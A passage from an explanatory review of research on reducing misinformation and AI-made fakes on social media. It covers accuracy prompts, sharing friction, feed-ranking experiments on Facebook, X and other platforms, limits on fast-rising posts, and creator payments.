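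On a real platform the effect was smaller still. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 33 million Facebook users. An advertisement about accuracy made those who had shared misinformation in the previous week 2.6% less likely to share any in the following hour. A reminder at the moment of sharing might work better than an advertisement in the feed. If a 2.6% cut applied to every share, the total would fall by about 8%, according to the formula with 0.78 further shares.

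Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections to compare several measures, including an extra confirmation click, a request to consider the content carefully, a fact-check, and a message that made people aware of misinformation. The awareness message worked best, reducing the sharing of false news and increasing the sharing of true news. According to their model, all the measures worked at least partly by making people think about their reputations. This fits poorly with the outrage view, which holds that people who share outrageous stories have little reputation to lose, but the experiment did not examine enraging posts separately.

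Accuracy prompts may have the least effect on the people whose sharing matters most. They had a larger effect on participants who were older, more reflective and more attentive, and a furious user scrolling a feed is probably less attentive than a paid volunteer. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* adds that nobody knows how the prompts affect "super-spreaders", who share a great deal of misinformation, because surveys may not include any.

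### Tests on enraging posts and on AI-made video

Anger lowers the amount of evidence people need before deciding to share, so an added pause ought to help most with enraging posts. Suzuki and Inaba (2025), in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, tested this with 400 X users in Japan. They wrote fictional posts that told men or women, or older or younger people, that the other group was treating them unfairly. Participants who said they would repost such a post then saw pop-ups imitating those on X:

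- The plain version invited them to add a comment, as Twitter had done in 2020. Afterwards 77.9% still wanted to share the post.
- Another version displayed a pie chart of the emotions that earlier readers had felt, and warned that the post might be trying to provoke an emotional response. Here 69.8% still wanted to share it.
- The most effective version displayed the chart and asked them to imagine followers who always smile at their posts. This left 66.3%.

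The plain pop-up stopped about 22% of intended shares, close to Twitter's own figure. The pop-up with the added message about followers stopped about 34%. Since that message doesn't mention truth, it may have worked by reminding people that others would see the post.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Suzuki and Inaba looked only at people who had already agreed to share, so a second question could only lower the number. Some would have changed their minds without any pop-up, but no group received the second question alone to measure how many. The percentages are based on fewer than 100 intended shares. Participants saw no pop-ups on true posts, so the study can't show whether the messages improved discernment or just discouraged sharing. Comparing the pop-ups with one another is safer, and only the version about followers did significantly better than the plain one.

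Researchers have studied AI-made video even less. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, gave half of 525 Colombian participants an accuracy prompt. The prompt made them less willing to share a false headline about mpox. It made no significant difference to sharing an AI-made video of a dog carrying a baby as a person would, and if anything slightly more people wanted to share it. Rojas-Constain suggests that the video may have looked too convincing for the prompt to raise doubts, or that people may not have cared whether a cute clip was real.

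These explanations lead to different predictions about an enraging fake. If people share a convincing clip because it looks real, the prompt will fail on an enraging fake too. If they share it because its truth hardly matters, the prompt could work better on an accusation of racism, where truth does matter. Results from one harmless video can't show which explanation is right, and neither experiment combined AI-made media with outrage.

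### Simulations of combined measures

Since each measure achieves little alone, Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated several at once. Their modest package had four parts:

1. A nudge reduces everyone's sharing of misinformation by 10%.
2. For 5% of the stories, the platform makes the story 10% less visible after two hours, for example by no longer recommending it.
3. The platform removes a fifth of those slowed stories after four hours.
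4. It keeps out accounts it had already banned by early 2021, and bans verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers if they spread three separate false stories.

Together these measures cut engagement with misinformation by 53%, compared with 26% for the nudge alone. A stricter package, with a 20% nudge and faster action on more stories, cut it by 63%. Most of the reduction probably came from the nudge and the bans, because the other two measures affected so few stories.

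Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed that a 10% nudge works on everyone, on every share. The Facebook trial suggests that a simple reminder achieves perhaps a quarter of that, which would weaken both packages. Speed still mattered in the simulations, where making every story 10% less visible after four hours reduced engagement by 45%, but a platform would have to identify every story in time to do that.

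Jahn and colleagues asked whether friction improves the quality of what people share or only reduces the quantity. They simulated a network in which each user either posts something new or reshares something from the feed. Friction stops a reshare with the same probability for every post. Users normally reshare the most engaging posts, but after friction stops them, some learn to choose by quality instead.

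Friction without learning reduced the number of posts but did not change their average quality. When friction stopped one reshare in ten and everyone learned from it, average quality rose by more than a third. Stopping more reshares gave no further improvement, because users who had learned to choose better posts had fewer chances to share them.

Both results depend on the model's assumptions. Friction alone could not raise quality much, because good and bad posts in the model are equally engaging on average. The benefit of learning depends on whether prompts teach users to recognise quality, an effect that is built into the model. Jahn and colleagues propose testing this by giving users short quizzes on a platform's rules before they can share. In November 2025 the University of Copenhagen (2025) described this field test as the next step, to be run on a major platform if one would cooperate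 and otherwise on a simulated one.

### What friction costs

Friction that applies to every post also slows true ones. If each share of an evacuation warning led to 0.9 more on average, friction that cut individual sharing by 20% would reduce the warning's reach by 64%. The people who give up on sharing when they see a pop-up matter more than the few seconds it takes each person.

If false posts are more infectious than true ones, however, uniform friction reduces their spread more. In the earlier example, each post of a true story led to an average of 0.5 further shares, and each post of a false one to 0.85. Cutting both rates by 10% shrinks the true story's average cascade from 2 posts to 1.8, a loss of 9%, and the false one's from 6.7 to 4.3, a loss of 36%. True posts then make up a larger share of the total, even though the friction applies equally to both. Jahn and colleagues found no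 such improvement because their good and bad posts were equally infectious. But an enraging true story, such as a genuine recording of police violence, may be as infectious as a fake and would then lose just as much.

Friction would also slow a fact-check that people share as an ordinary post, though it would slow the fact-check less than the fake if fewer people want to share the fact-check. It would not slow a Community Note, because nobody has to repost the note. Friction and notes should therefore work well together, although friction leaves fewer reposts for a late note to prevent.

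A platform could reduce this drawback by slowing only some posts. TikTok's warning applied to videos that fact-checkers had already examined, which spares true posts but means waiting for the fact-check. Suzuki and Inaba designed their pop-ups for posts with high anger scores, which software could assign immediately without judging whether a post is true. This rule would slow the Pikesville fake from its first repost if the software could detect anger in a recording, but it would also slow angry posts about genuine scandals.

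## What changing the ranking of feeds does

Changing how a platform ranks posts can greatly alter what people see. In experiments on Facebook, people saw 31% less material from untrustworthy sources when the company hid reshared posts, and 43% fewer uncivil posts when it showed the newest posts first. Their political attitudes hardly changed. Later experiments on X and other platforms changed feelings about the opposing political party by about two points out of 100, or not at all. None of these experiments measured how far a false post spread or assessed AI-made media separately.

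### How a feed gets its order

Engagement-based ranking gives every post a score for each user and shows the posts with the highest scores first. In simplified form:

score = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + *w*₃ × *p*₃ + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability that the user will react in a particular way, such as liking or sharing the post. Each *w* is the number of points the platform gives that reaction. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Software learns to make the predictions from past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights.

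Suppose a platform has to rank two posts for one user: photographs of a school concert and a fabricated clip of a head teacher insulting pupils.

| Reaction | Points | Chance for the concert | Chance for the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Angry face | 5 | 0% | 8% |
| Comment | 10 | 2% | 2% |
| Share | 20 | 1% | 1% |

The concert scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70. The clip scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.85, so the user sees the clip first. If the platform lowers the weight on the angry face from 5 to 1.5, the clip's score falls to 0.57 and the concert moves to the top. Any weight below about 3.1 reverses the order.

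Lowering only the weight on anger may not be enough. If the clip had a 2.5% chance of a share, it would score 0.75 even with no points for anger and would still rank above the concert. This is realistic because posts that provoke outrage tend to collect more comments and shares as well as more angry reactions.

### Facebook's weight on anger

In 2016 Facebook added five reactions to the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported in The Washington Post that the ranking algorithm had counted an angry reaction five times as heavily as a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five new reactions had received the higher weight, so the company had favoured strong reactions in general. That is a fair point about Facebook's intentions, but enraging posts still benefited from the rule.

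*How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that internal research in 2018 found posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. According to CBS News, a January 2020 memo recorded a cut in the weight of angry reactions from 5 points to 1.5, and Facebook lowered it to zero that September. Company data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence" (Nieman Lab, 2021).

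This is the most direct evidence that a platform can reduce misinformation by giving anger less weight. But the findings reached the public through leaked documents, so outsiders can't check how the company identified misinformation or accounted for other changes to the feed at the time.

The documents also show why demoting a single post can fail. Facebook could halve the score of a post its algorithms judged bad, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, according to Nieman Lab, so those posts stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. Facebook also gave live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts until January 2021, when it capped the multiplier at 60. To limit the spread of a fake that is already going viral, a platform therefore has to cap its score or stop recommending it.

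### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Milli and colleagues tested how engagement-based ranking affects what people see, apart from their own choice of accounts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. The table shows how much the ratings of the algorithm's tweets differed from those of the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

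| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that about 68% of the algorithm's tweets were angrier than the average tweet in the chronological set. The algorithm also chose tweets that were more hostile to the other political side (+0.24), and readers felt worse about that side after reading them (−0.17). The algorithm amplified anger more than any other emotion, so the audit supports the outrage view better than the word counts in the early moral contagion studies do.

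Users did not want the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them. One remedy would be to rank by what people say they want, so Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person had rated most worth seeing. It contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so such a feed might do little to limit fakes that vilify opponents.

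The simulated feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already picked by the algorithm, while a platform could draw on many more. The audit also covered only one moment. If users learn from likes to express more outrage, as earlier experiments suggest, ranking may have made the chronological tweets angrier too, and the audit would understate ranking's influence.

### The 2020 election experiments

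During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users who agreed to take part. One experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For three months from late September, some of them saw the newest posts first while the rest kept the usual ranking. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports the team's results.

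On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% fewer uncivil posts but 68.8% more material from untrustworthy sources (about 4.4% of the feed, up from 2.6%). On Instagram, it contained 22.1% more untrustworthy material and no fewer uncivil posts. Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have promoted incivility while limiting material from unreliable sources, so a platform can evidently treat the two separately.

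People also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook with the chronological feed. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. This fits the sceptics' warning that people who want certain material will find it elsewhere, though Iyer does not report what they watched there.

Another experiment removed all reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds for three months. This cut material from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. Participants also knew less about the news, because reshares carry more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Neither experiment significantly changed polarization. A third experiment reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about one-third, and it did not change polarization or belief in false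 claims either.

The most relevant of Meta's experiments appeared only in July 2026. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, studied sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the researchers removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months. Exposure to the sources fell by about 70%, but people's belief in false claims, their ability to tell true claims from false ones and the other outcomes did not change.

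One explanation is that the experiment had little to remove. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, and the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a person viewed each day. But exposure was very uneven, with about 23% of Facebook accounts receiving nearly 80% of the material. For the most exposed 2.5%, it made up about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. Beliefs did not change among heavy users either, although those estimates are less precise.

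### The dispute over the null results

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta changed the ranked feed during the study, introducing 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. The study therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual.

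Correcting for the emergency changes makes the difference between the feeds smaller but probably doesn't reverse it. If the share of untrustworthy material in the chronological feed is 100, the ranked feed's share was about 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, still about a fifth less than in the chronological feed. The changes covered only part of the experiment, which makes the correction smaller, but Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthy sources differently, so the two figures don't combine exactly.

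Facebook stopped giving points for angry reactions in the month the experiments began, so the experiments can't show how the feed affected people in the years when an angry reaction earned five points.

Meta's definition of an untrustworthy source also leaves gaps. Meta counted a source as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice, so a new account posting a convincing fake would count as trustworthy. UTS notes that fact-checkers published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, although software then applied their verdicts to many matching posts. For COVID vaccines, misleading posts that nobody flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught.

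Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate the collaboration, said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. But he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, as Iyer reports.

The experiments are good evidence that three months of a somewhat cleaner feed does little to change Americans' political attitudes. They provide much less evidence about harms that don't depend on attitudes, such as the threats that followed the Pikesville clip within hours.

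### Moving hostile posts and switching the algorithm on X

Researchers can also change feeds without a platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under a different title) describes a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and the extension moved posts that showed at least four.

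The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use and seven of changed feeds. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test that reduced hostile posts and 529 were in a test that increased them. Each test had its own control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

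In surveys inside the feed, anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. The effect was gone by the final survey, which suggests that anger from a feed is brief. It can still do harm, since people can share a fake before the anger passes.

The preprint also reports how often people reshared posts. The group shown fewer hostile posts had a reshare rate of 0.46%, against 0.74% in its control group, and the group shown more had a rate of 1.07%, against 0.52% in its control group. Both differences are in the direction the outrage view predicts, but neither is statistically significant. The study was too small to settle how ranking affects resharing, the outcome that matters most for the spread of fakes.

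In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on one or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Neither feed changed affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on current political issues, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the algorithm off did not become less conservative.

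The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following. If so, the null results from Meta have another explanation, because turning off a ranking system does not make people unfollow the accounts it led them to. But the researchers could not rule out that people who had already chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence.

News organisations' posts appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while political activists' posts appeared 27% more often. This result may matter more for verification, because a user of the algorithmic feed is less likely to come across a newsroom's report that a clip is fake.

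### Promoting constructive posts

Most of these experiments took something away. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, described by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, mostly tested adding or promoting better posts. It covered Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

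- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both parties to value.
- One added news from 95 reliable and politically varied sources.

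Together, the alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Individually, only two had a significant effect. The one that moved outrage down reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. Promoting constructive posts without demoting outrage had no significant effect, although the researchers could not statistically distinguish its effect from that of the version that also demoted outrage.

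The changes had little effect on daily use, which fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the feed added news or challenged stereotypes. None of the changes, including adding news, improved people's knowledge of the news.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everybody's feed, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers. That is plausible but untested. Fewer than a quarter of the people who installed the extension answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed from the rest.

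Other recent work examines how feed ranking affects what people believe about the world or each other. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which alternatives to engagement-based ranking led to more accurate beliefs. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a field experiment on Bluesky with a feed that showed less in-group, moral and emotional content. Users judged other people's norms more accurately and enjoyed the platform as much as before. Judging norms more accurately might make them less likely to believe a fabricated clip of a hateful opponent.

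### Whether anyone measured the spread of fakes

| Experiment | Participants | Duration | Main result | What it measured about false media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No change in polarization | Exposure to untrustworthy sources |
| No reshared posts, 2020 | Recruited from 193,880 Facebook users | 3 months | No change in polarization, less news knowledge | Exposure to untrustworthy sources |
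| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Nearly 16,000 | 3 months | No change in beliefs | Exposure, belief in false claims, discernment |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points warmer or colder to the other party | Nothing |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | More conservative opinions, no change in polarization | Nothing |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months | Polarization down by 0.027 standard deviations | News knowledge only |

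The Meta experiments measured how often people saw unreliable sources, not how often they saw false posts. The experiments on X and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge mainly measured feelings, opinions and engagement. Piccardi and colleagues scored only the text of posts, so their extension would not have moved an enraging video with a bland caption.

Experiments of this kind could not easily have measured the spread of false posts, because they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people on platforms with hundreds of millions of accounts. Even if a participant did not see a false post, it would go on spreading through other users. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, the reduction in spread would build up along the chain of reposts, as it does with friction. To measure this, a platform would have to apply different rankings to whole communities or countries, or to randomly chosen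 posts, and compare how far false posts travelled under each ranking.

### Holding back fast-rising posts

A platform could also stop recommending any post that spreads unusually fast until somebody has reviewed it. If it held every post that reached 1,000 shares within an hour, a fake that would have gained 20,000 shares would be held after 5% of them. If reviewers then caught it and the platform blocked further sharing, the hold would prevent the other 95%. Community Notes, which typically appear much later, prevent 12% to 16%.

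A limit that holds fast-spreading posts for review also delays posts that aren't fake. If 2,000 posts a day reach the limit and 100 of them are fakes, the platform delays 1,900 other posts, including breaking news and warnings. It would also need enough reviewers to clear those posts within an hour or two.

The only estimate of the benefit comes from simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, which assumed that a platform could recognise misleading stories. A rule based on speed doesn't require this at first, but the platform still needs a verdict before it can release or block the post. In Pikesville an official verdict took 99 days, so a platform would have had to release the clip while it was still unproven or suppress a recording that might have been real until the verdict came.

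Speed may also be a poor signal of falsehood. González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation on Facebook in 2020 spread more slowly than other posts, so a speed limit there would mostly have caught accurate or harmless posts from popular Pages. It would have worked better on Twitter before 2018, where fact-checked falsehoods spread faster than true stories. If the platform only stops recommending a celebrity's post, the celebrity's followers can still see and repost it.

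### Paying creators

Several platforms pay popular creators more when their posts get more views or engagement. These payments can reward creators for posting enraging fakes, even on subjects they do not care about. Ranking and payment reinforce each other, because posts that the algorithm promotes also earn more.

Withholding payment does not require fast verification, because platforms pay creators some time after people see their posts. A note that appears after 18 hours is too late to prevent most reposts but early enough to stop the payment. However, fakes cost so little to make that they can remain profitable even if most of them earn nothing. Suppose each costs $1 and earns $10 on average. If the platform withholds payment for 80% of them, average earnings fall to $2, which is still more than the cost. Suspending a creator from the payment scheme after one or two fakes would deter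 more, because the creator would lose all future income from the scheme, including income from honest posts.

The ranking experiments did not change what creators earned. Stray and colleagues think creators' incentives could matter even more than users' influence on one another, because politicians, journalists and influencers might write differently if a widely used algorithm stopped rewarding hostility. Their experiment could not test this, since a creator would hardly notice a change in a few thousand feeds. Payment rules do not influence people with other motives, such as the maker of the Pikesville recording.
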